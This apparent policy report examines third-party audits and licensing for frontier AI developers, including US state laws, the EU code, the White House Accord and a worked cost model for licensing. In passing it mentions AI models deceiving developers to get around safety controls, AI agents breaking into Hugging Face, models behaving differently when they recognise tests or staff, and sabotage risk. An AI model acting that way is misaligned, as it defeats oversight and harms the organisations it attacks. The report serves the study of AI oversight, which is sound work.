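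Secure environments let an auditor run tests and take away the results without being able to copy the model. They can also protect the auditor's secrets, such as test questions. A developer that keeps those questions can train its next model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on such questions without consent. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data among the questions to detect later whether a model has learned from them. AVERI's pilot with Google was an attempt to protect both sides' secrets at once.

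Under tiered disclosure, the board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full audit report, while the public gets a shorter or redacted version. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive details, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. One remedy is for an outsider to read the full text and report whether the redactions are justified, as METR has done for one safety document.

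Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor mainly needs access to people, and that one with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. But he also warned that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The Gujarat experiment offers only limited reassurance about this risk. Its auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant and had little time to form friendships with staff.

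An auditor should also make some of her checks through ordinary accounts that neither the model nor the developer's staff can identify as hers. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that AI models gave more cautious answers to users they identified as AI company employees, although the effects were small on average. An auditor with a specially approved account would also learn little about whether the developer notices suspicious customers.

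Good security removes much of the developer's case for refusing access, especially at AL1 and AL2, but the developer may still refuse for fear of embarrassment or legal trouble.

### Who could do the audits

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and hidden aims, had 15 to 20. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, SecureBio in biological risk and Transluce in tests that examine a model's internal workings. AVERI, where Brundage works, focuses on the practice of auditing.

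Of the government bodies, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI had substantially less. Both mostly test models, and assessing a company's management requires different skills. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards. All eight are based in the United States or Britain. Few outsiders have assessed Chinese frontier models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none who had tested one before release.

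Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. No organisation of 20 people can do this alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists or partner with a large accounting, law or security firm, while remaining responsible for the whole report.

The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares. Former employees may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members own them if they disclosed it. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, but it is weaker than a full ban because a specialist with shares may be the only person on the team who can judge a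 technical finding.

Brundage and colleagues think existing talent could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest if every developer asked for it at once. Their estimate deserves some caution because the group includes staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI, which could all gain work or influence if audits became compulsory. A shortage of auditors can also weaken a rule. The EU's code of practice asks developers for independent outside evaluations, but makes an allowance for those that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

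### Accreditation, oversight and other ways of paying

Accreditation would let a recognised body certify auditors before they start work. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biology or security, and a way to withdraw them. This would help customers and regulators identify competent teams. California has already legislated on who may act as an auditor. But certification, which Gujarat's auditors also had, can show that someone knows how to measure a danger without giving them any reason to report it.

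For this reason Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would write standards, inspect completed audits and bar bad auditors, and the government would give final approval to the standards. New York's experience suggests that such a body would need considerable expertise. The city agency reviewed 32 audits and missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff later identified.

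A cooling-off period would stop people from moving directly between an auditor and a developer. It reduces the temptation to please a future employer or go easy on former colleagues. The drawback is serious in a field of a few hundred people, since a two-year ban could exclude the people who know where a developer's weaknesses are. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, without leading an audit. To ensure that lead auditors actually lead, they would consider requiring them to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

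Changing who pays auditors would address the conflict of interest more directly. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They call for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

- **Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to pay for accurate audits. But that reason extends only to losses they cover, and insurers have asked governments to settle whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies.
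- **Business customers** could pay for audits of the models they use. They would care about reliability and data security, but less about harm to people who never bought the product.
- **An industry levy** would spread the cost, and even a small one could pay for many more auditors. If developers controlled the fund, however, they would still be choosing their own examiners.
- **A regulator's fund** comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement. It would free auditors from the developer's commercial pressure but might expose them to political pressure, which is already a concern at CAISI's successor.

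A regulator's fund is the most promising of these if an independent body also appoints the auditors and a second team repeats some of their work. Gujarat's old system already had certification and limits on how long an auditor could serve the same plant, but auditors still filed false reports. The experiment added outside appointment, adequate pay and surprise checks, and the reports became much more accurate.

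Even then, the auditor would need a legal right of access. Gujarat could order a plant that failed to submit an audit to close, and could cut off its water and electricity. A frontier developer that takes part voluntarily can refuse an unwelcome auditor access to its next model, regardless of who pays for the audit.

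## Audit laws, pledges and the audits done so far

No American law now in force requires frontier AI developers to undergo third-party audits, though state laws set duties that an auditor could check. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule that they set out in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency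 report that summarises their risk assessments. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that this report must describe the role of any outside evaluators. A developer that used none can say so and still comply.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. The usual 15-day deadline shrinks to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

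- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and people die or are hurt as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around safety controls.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Members of the public can't sue over such failures, but employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns.

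New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same basic design but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Under either law, an auditor could search a company's incident logs for events it should have reported and check whether staff followed the framework before each release. In California, the auditor could also compare the quarterly summaries with the test results behind them. But SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, as California State Assembly analysts noted, so the auditor would have no criteria from the law for judging the framework itself.

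California's legislators have twice tried to make audits compulsory. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. An early version of SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as SB 1047's pared-down successor, would have required them from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final Act does not require audits.

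Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The quarterly summaries partly address this by giving officials information that journalists don't have. But the developer writes them, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to regularly check them against the company's records.

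### The first year of SB 53

The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors, published on 10 November 2026. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

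The paper considers the checking unfinished after a year. It says California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It also lists choices California faces early in implementation, including basic ones such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

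They aim to guide officials, not to measure how many companies kept their promises. Several authors also have ties to the system they describe. One has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

A break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had already exposed the weakness in incident reporting. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

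OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law, proposing in August that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

An audit that only tests compliance would not have closed this gap, because it can't hold a company to a stricter standard than the law does. If the state was right about the threshold, an auditor checking OpenAI's compliance would have agreed that the company owed California no report.

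### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois Act, SB 315, requires audits of large frontier developers, which it defines by the same computation and revenue thresholds as California. According to a law firm's guide republished on Mondaq, each company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

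The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. She also assesses the internal controls that are supposed to keep the developer compliant, which can uncover problems that the first check would miss. Suppose Norrland, the invented developer, reported all three of its incidents on time, but only because one conscientious engineer happened to tell the legal department. Norrland complied each time, but its controls are poor, and it will probably miss a deadline once that engineer leaves.

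The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

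The Act avoids one weakness of New York City's hiring audits, where nobody could tell which employers were required to have an audit. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must register with the Illinois agency and renew their details every year, so officials should be able to see which developers have not filed a report.

A bad report leads to a penalty only if the attorney general decides to sue, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An Illinois auditor would have to describe the Norrland safety board's premature approval of N5, though she could still conclude that the company had substantially complied overall. The public would get a redacted account within a month, and the attorney general might seek a fine. The guide lists only financial penalties, so N5 would probably stay on sale.

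The fines are small for companies of this size. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least about that much, so a developer that skipped its first audit could pay no more in fines than it would have spent on a thorough one. Larger penalties for later violations and the embarrassment of a missing report make skipping audits a poor long-term plan. But the fines give a developer little reason to buy a thorough audit when a cheaper one would satisfy the law. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

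Most of this work is what Brundage and colleagues call verification. The auditor also examines controls across the company, so her work could go beyond AAL-1. Whether it reaches AAL-2 will depend on how many records she sees and whether she can repeat the company's tests.

The first audit is more than a year away and may never happen. Illinois passed the Act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and a federal law overriding state rules could remove the audit requirement before any auditor starts work.

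### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, as another law-firm guide on Mondaq states explicitly, and no developer in California has to have one yet. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could therefore mislead readers.

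From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from offering or carrying out a "covered" AI audit without first registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Applicants must list the laws they audit against, their certifications and the standards they follow. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

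The law also bars an auditor from taking on a company if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, and from reviewing her own earlier work. She can't assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at that company within the past 12 months. This cooling-off rule is narrow, which helps a field with so few experts. An engineer who ran Norrland's model security last spring could not audit that security now, but might be able to audit Norrland's incident reporting. The law presumably still allows the conflict of interest created by ordinary audit fees, because otherwise no developer could hire an auditor.

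Each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations, the results, any remedies for the deficiencies found and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Requiring a statement of limitations makes it harder for an auditor who saw only a few documents to write as if she had inspected the whole company. The Agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, which will make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, although an accounting licence does not show that its holder understands frontier models.

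SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. Auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to assess them may apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must report each year to the Agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. The Agency must also let companies reuse audits they commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements, after a check for gaps. An Illinois audit might therefore also count in California.

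The main incentive for a developer to commission an audit is legal. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. The guide suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but warns that the exact meaning is unclear. Suppose N5 deletes a hospital's records, and the hospital sues. Norrland could present its audit as evidence of care, but the court could still find it liable. If the auditor had warned Norrland about deleted files and it did nothing, the hospital would want the court to see the same report. A developer that expects bad findings might therefore choose not to commission an audit, as some New York City employers may have done.

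Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The Agency must now publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The order also opens the auditor registry earlier, although the guide gives two dates for the opening, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Registration will still not be compulsory until 2029.

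The order also gave the Agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations, developed with national experts, on four stronger measures:

- placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices
- having IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which the government would verify
- wider incident reporting, to include cases where a developer loses control of a model

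The second measure would provide the check that SB 53 lacks, and the fourth could cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether the Agency met the deadline. Making any of these measures mandatory would probably require a new law.

### External evaluation under the EU's code

The EU comes closer to requiring outside scrutiny today, though of AI models rather than the companies that develop them. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

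The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator (the code's example is a public call lasting 20 working days) but could not appoint one. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

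Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the developer. The first lets a company forgo outside evaluators if it believes its new model is no more dangerous than the last, but outsiders can add most when that belief is wrong. The second allows for a real shortage of evaluators, but the developer's own terms can make the shortage worse. A specialist might turn down an offer of five days' access through a restricted interface, and the developer could then say it had found nobody. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, so it can test a doubtful claim.

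### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As National Law Review describes it, the companies undertake to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.
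2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that the company deals with them.

Many banks and public companies have similar arrangements. The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, what methods auditors should use or whether anyone outside the company may read the results. A company might satisfy the phrase "auditor or evaluator" by contracting with a firm that only tests models.

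The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce a process for introducing the internal controls by that day. They committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

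These dates are awkwardly ordered, because the auditor can arrive a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls she is supposed to assess. The board committee may meet on the day the company settles them, so its first review will probably cover plans and appointments, with few or no audit findings.

Four weeks is also very little time to find an auditor, agree on access and write a confidentiality contract, especially if six companies are approaching the same few auditors at once. Companies that already work with outside evaluators have an advantage. Others may turn to large accounting firms, which have staff available but little experience with frontier models. By January we may know who the auditors are but not what access they have.

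The Accord could still lead to something stronger, as its text acknowledges that turning these steps into law may make sense over time. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the task force, suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify compliance and enforce it, according to MeriTalk. Trump announced the task force on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due around the beginning of February, just after the companies' January deadline.

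### Pledges to embed outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate promise to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei proposed the practice for AI companies and committed Anthropic to it whether or not its rivals followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would match the commitment.

Anthropic's pledge is stricter than the Accord on publication. It would give evaluators a right to publish their findings, whereas an auditor hired under the Accord might report only to the board.

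No one has confirmed that either company has an embedded evaluator at work, and the December dates apply to the Accord's external auditors, a separate commitment. A company could try to satisfy both promises with one appointment. That would require fewer of the scarce experts, but someone who advised on a control should not later certify it. The pledges will be easier to judge once the companies name the evaluators and say what they may see, and once an evaluator has published something the company would have preferred to keep private.

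### Dates still ahead

| Date | What is due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing controls | Voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE takes effect in New York; large frontier developers must start registering in Illinois | State law |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting | Voluntary |
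| 1 May 2027 | California publishes criteria for IVOs | Executive order |
| 1 May or 1 December 2027 | California opens its registry of auditors | Executive order |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's annual audits become compulsory | State law |
| 1 January 2029 | California bans covered audits by unregistered auditors | State law |

### Reviews already done

All the reviews completed so far depended on the developer's consent. The closest to an audit is METR's AAL-1 review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against the people using them. METR read the unredacted report and broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk, but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

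The review was a real check on a specific claim, and METR could say whether the redactions hid anything important. But it started from Anthropic's account of its own models and safeguards, much of which METR had to take on trust, so it does not reach AAL-2. The main model in the report, Claude Opus 4, was already on sale, so the review could not have affected the decision to release it. Its most likely effect was on how Anthropic argues such cases in future.

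UK AISI and Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, early enough in principle to influence the launch. But they had only a few days, and testing a model does not qualify for an AAL unless someone also checks the company's statements about it.

When UK AISI simulated supply-chain attacks, it had deeper access to GPT-6 Astra, since it could run the model without its usual filters and read the model's written reasoning. That access, together with a review of the relevant documents, could have supported an AAL-1 opinion, but UK AISI did not set out to check OpenAI's management or records. The changes OpenAI is known to have made before release followed its own tests, so they are not evidence that outside scrutiny worked.

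CAISI may have seen more unreleased models than any private auditor, but so little of its work is public that outsiders can't assign it an assurance level or trace changes to it.

AVERI's August pilot with Google tested a way to protect both sides' confidential information during an audit. The pilot produced no opinion on whether Google's safety claims are true, so it does not qualify for an AAL.

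METR has also worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI allowed that investigation after the harm had occurred, whereas Illinois will require an audit every year, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

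## Licensing, the argument for it and the objections

An Illinois audit could expose the mistakes of Norrland, the invented developer, but it probably wouldn't take N5 off the market. A licensing authority could stop Norrland from releasing N5.

### What makes something a licence

A licence is permission from a public authority that a developer legally needs to train, use or release a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for the United States, calls this "approval regulation" and adds that the regulator must base its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The developer therefore has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas an authority that can only block models already on sale has to show that a model is dangerous.

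The easiest way to tell a licence from similar instruments is to ask what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give its name, owners and contacts | The developer may go ahead |
| Notification | Announce a step before taking it | The developer may go ahead, sometimes after a waiting period |
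| Certification | Satisfy a certifier that it meets a standard | The developer may go ahead without the certificate |
| Power to recall or block | Nothing in advance | The model stays in use |
| Licence | Apply and obtain permission | The developer must wait |

The name of a regulatory instrument can be misleading. An aircraft's "type certificate" is a licence, because airlines may not carry passengers in a design that lacks one. American drug law from 1938 looked like licensing but was a notification system with a veto. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it didn't, the company could start selling. Congress did not require the FDA to explicitly approve new drugs until 1962.

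### What a government could license, and when

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides development into three stages, each of which could need its own licence: setting up the computers, training the model and deploying it. In the paper's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres it provides, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering it to customers. A government could also license internal use separately, or license the company as a whole.

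| What needs a licence | When the authority decides | What this form is best placed to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Before a data centre hosts large training runs | Insecure buildings and networks, and developers unknown to the authority |
| Training run | Before training, with checks during it | Poor protection against theft, and sudden jumps in capability |
| Internal use | Before staff put the model to work | Dangers from models that the company never sells |
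| Release | Before customers get access | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the finished product |
| Company | Before any frontier work, then at each renewal | Bad management and insider threats across all its models |

A release licence would come too late for some of these problems. Norrland's researchers kept spare copies of N5's weights on a poorly protected server, and a thief could have taken them before anyone applied to release the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, add that developers often use a model internally or give it to paid testers before release, and may never release some models. They point to two American precedents for controlling development. Experimental aircraft need special certification before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, screen the people who handle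 them and submit to inspections.

A licence to train has the opposite weakness, because the authority must decide before the model exists. It can judge only the developer's plan, security and forecast of what the model will be able to do.

The authority also needs a rule for who must apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the rule should depend on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, rather than on the computation used to train one model. They take no position on licensing itself. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the usual training threshold of 10^26 operations. It did well partly because it used more computation when answering questions, which the threshold doesn't count.

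Counting the computation is difficult too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation spent on generating training data, or on a run that failed and had to restart. A developer could choose whichever counting method kept its model just under the threshold.

A company licence avoids these disputes and covers models that change every week. However, suspending the licence over one bad model would stop all the company's frontier work, so the authority might hesitate to do it. Banks need a licence to operate and separate permission for some major steps. A similar combination would suit AI, with a licence for the company and a separate decision on any model that reaches a new level of dangerous capability.

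### The proposal from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to prominence when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that he said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw licences from those that broke safety standards. Other accounts of his testimony were less definite. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him suggesting "licensing and testing requirements", while SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted "licensing or registration requirements". Registration would have been weaker than licensing, because a registration office could not have refused anyone. The law firm Pillsbury listed senators from both parties who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham.

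Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues made the policy case more cautiously. They wanted governments to develop safety standards and learn more about frontier models first. Licensing would be one way to enforce the standards, alongside voluntary certification and fines, and would be justified only for the highest-risk activities. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be too burdensome for the risk involved. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would have needed the licences.

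In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a five-part framework for AI legislation. The first part was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Crowell & Moring noted that the body could audit companies that applied for licences. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described the requirement as registration for companies that develop sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations. The senators' *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* also proposed duties to disclose information and a right to human review of some AI decisions. It set out principles and left the test for granting a licence to later legislation.

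Fortune (2025) described Altman's May 2025 Senate testimony, which stressed innovation, as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. But the idea of licensing survived in Congress. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported on a bipartisan bill, backed by Hawley, to set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. The results would help the Energy secretary design a permanent framework.

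In August 2026, the think tank Third Way made a more urgent case in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026). The paper proposed that every new frontier model should have to pass an independent review before its release in the United States. Reviewers would consult intelligence agencies, publish as much of their reasoning as they could and keep checking models after release. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit.

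Sexton suggested two ways to organise the reviews. CAISI could do them itself, which would be simple and would give reviewers easier access to classified information, but would leave the president able to influence the decision. Or the government could license private auditors, who might be better protected from political pressure but could end up giving approval without real scrutiny because the developers would pay them.

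### The argument and its premises

The case for licensing depends on four claims: that a frontier model may harm people who never chose to use it, that its release may be irreversible, that tests can detect the danger beforehand, and that a regulator can judge the results.

The claim about outsiders is the easiest to defend, because someone infected with an engineered virus gains nothing from the model that helped to make it and had no say in its release. One objection is that victims can already sue, so developers have good reason to take care even without a licensing requirement. The threat of lawsuits may work for harm a company can afford to pay for, but a pandemic could cost far more than the company is worth.

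Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central regulator but gives further reasons not to rely on lawsuits. Only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. Judges and juries would also set the first safety standards case by case, after accidents. He thinks prosecuting people who misuse AI is not enough either, because a model that enabled 10,000 frauds a day could overwhelm the police.

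Whether a release can be reversed depends on how the developer releases the model. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, or weights that have been stolen. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, as Anthropic did worldwide with Fable 5 after a government order in June 2026. For such a model, a power to block may be nearly as good as a licence if the danger would appear gradually. But blocking would come too late if the harm could happen in the first few days, or if users could obtain dangerous instructions that remained useful after the shutdown.

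The claim that tests can detect danger is weaker. Anderljung and colleagues give as one of their main arguments for regulation that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice. But if testers miss those capabilities, a licensing authority that relies on their tests will miss them too. Smith accepts that even leading developers have discovered problems after releasing their models. A model that recognises tests could also behave well during the authority's tests and badly afterwards.

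Imperfect tests can still be useful, as when OpenAI's own tests revealed GPT-6 Astra's dangerous cyber abilities before its release. To allow for what tests miss, a licence can also require the developer to monitor use and report problems. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so that they would have time to repair weaknesses before attackers could use the same model.

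The hardest premise to establish is that the regulator can judge whether a model is safe, because a licensing authority, like auditors, would lack an agreed safety standard. Without one, an official might refuse everything that looks risky, or approve anything with complete paperwork. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements for each model while it is in training, along with an experiment to test each requirement. This would let standards develop case by case. But the paper counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the plan's main challenges, so the procedure only partly answers the objection.

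A narrower licence would be easier to justify now because it would depend on questions that are much easier to answer than whether a model is "safe". Inspectors could test the protection of a model's weights as an AAL-2 auditor would. An authority could also check whether a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons withstand a specified attack.

### Twenty models and an imperfect test

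Suppose developers apply to release 20 models in a year. Two are dangerous, and the authority doesn't know which. Its test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for frontier models.

On average, the authority stops 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous models and lets 0.4 through. It also stops 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 safe models, so more than half of the models it stops are safe. If the test's errors on the two dangerous models are independent, it catches both in 64 per cent of years (0.8 × 0.8).

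Let *H* be the harm prevented by stopping one dangerous model, and *D* the cost of wrongly holding one safe model. Leaving aside the cost of running the system, licensing pays if

1.6*H* > 1.8*D*

which means that *H* must be more than about 1.1 times *D*. The result changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models wrongly held | Licensing pays if *H* exceeds |
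|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.1*D* |
| Developers would have stopped one of the two themselves | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3*D* |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.8*D* |
| One dangerous model appears every ten years | 0.08 | 1.99 | 25*D* |

In the last case, about 96 per cent of the models the authority stops are safe. Licensing would still be worthwhile if a dangerous model could cause a pandemic, which would do far more harm than 25 mistaken delays, but not if the danger were a modest increase in online fraud. The public might also lose patience with an authority that was nearly always wrong when it stopped a model, even if its work did more good than harm.

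The calculation so far leaves out the time that every application takes. Suppose each review lasts one month and a wrongly held model loses another three. The 18 safe models lose a total of 18 months waiting for a decision, and the mistaken holds add 5.4 months. The total delay is 23.4 months for 1.6 dangerous models stopped, or almost 15 months for each one. If the authority tested models while developers were doing their own final checks, this could eliminate the one-month wait and reduce the delay per dangerous model stopped to about three and a half months. Starting reviews earlier could therefore save more time than making the test more accurate.

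A developer that is refused a licence should have to repair the model or identify an error in the test before reapplying. Otherwise, it could resubmit a dangerous model unchanged. If that model had a 20 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would have a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

*H* also depends on which other models are available. If a rival already offers a model with the same dangerous ability, stopping this one prevents little harm.

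### Who would control the gate

Regulated companies often gain influence over their regulator. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because officials in a technical field depend on the companies' knowledge, talk to them constantly and come to see problems the way the companies do. Anderljung and colleagues recommend rotating officials between posts, consulting independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. These measures help, but the small number of AI experts makes all of them harder to carry out, a problem auditors share.

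Ball is more worried about other industries. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies may all lose business to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. They might, for example, ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. Legislators could address this objection by limiting the regulator's powers to a short list of catastrophic risks, so that it could not refuse a licence because a model threatened somebody's income.

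Licensing could also protect the largest developers from competition, because they can most easily pay for lawyers and wait months for a license. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. The problem is limited while the rules cover only frontier developers, because there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in America, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its systems. But a fixed computation threshold would bring in smaller companies every year as chips became cheaper, so the authority would have to keep raising the threshold.

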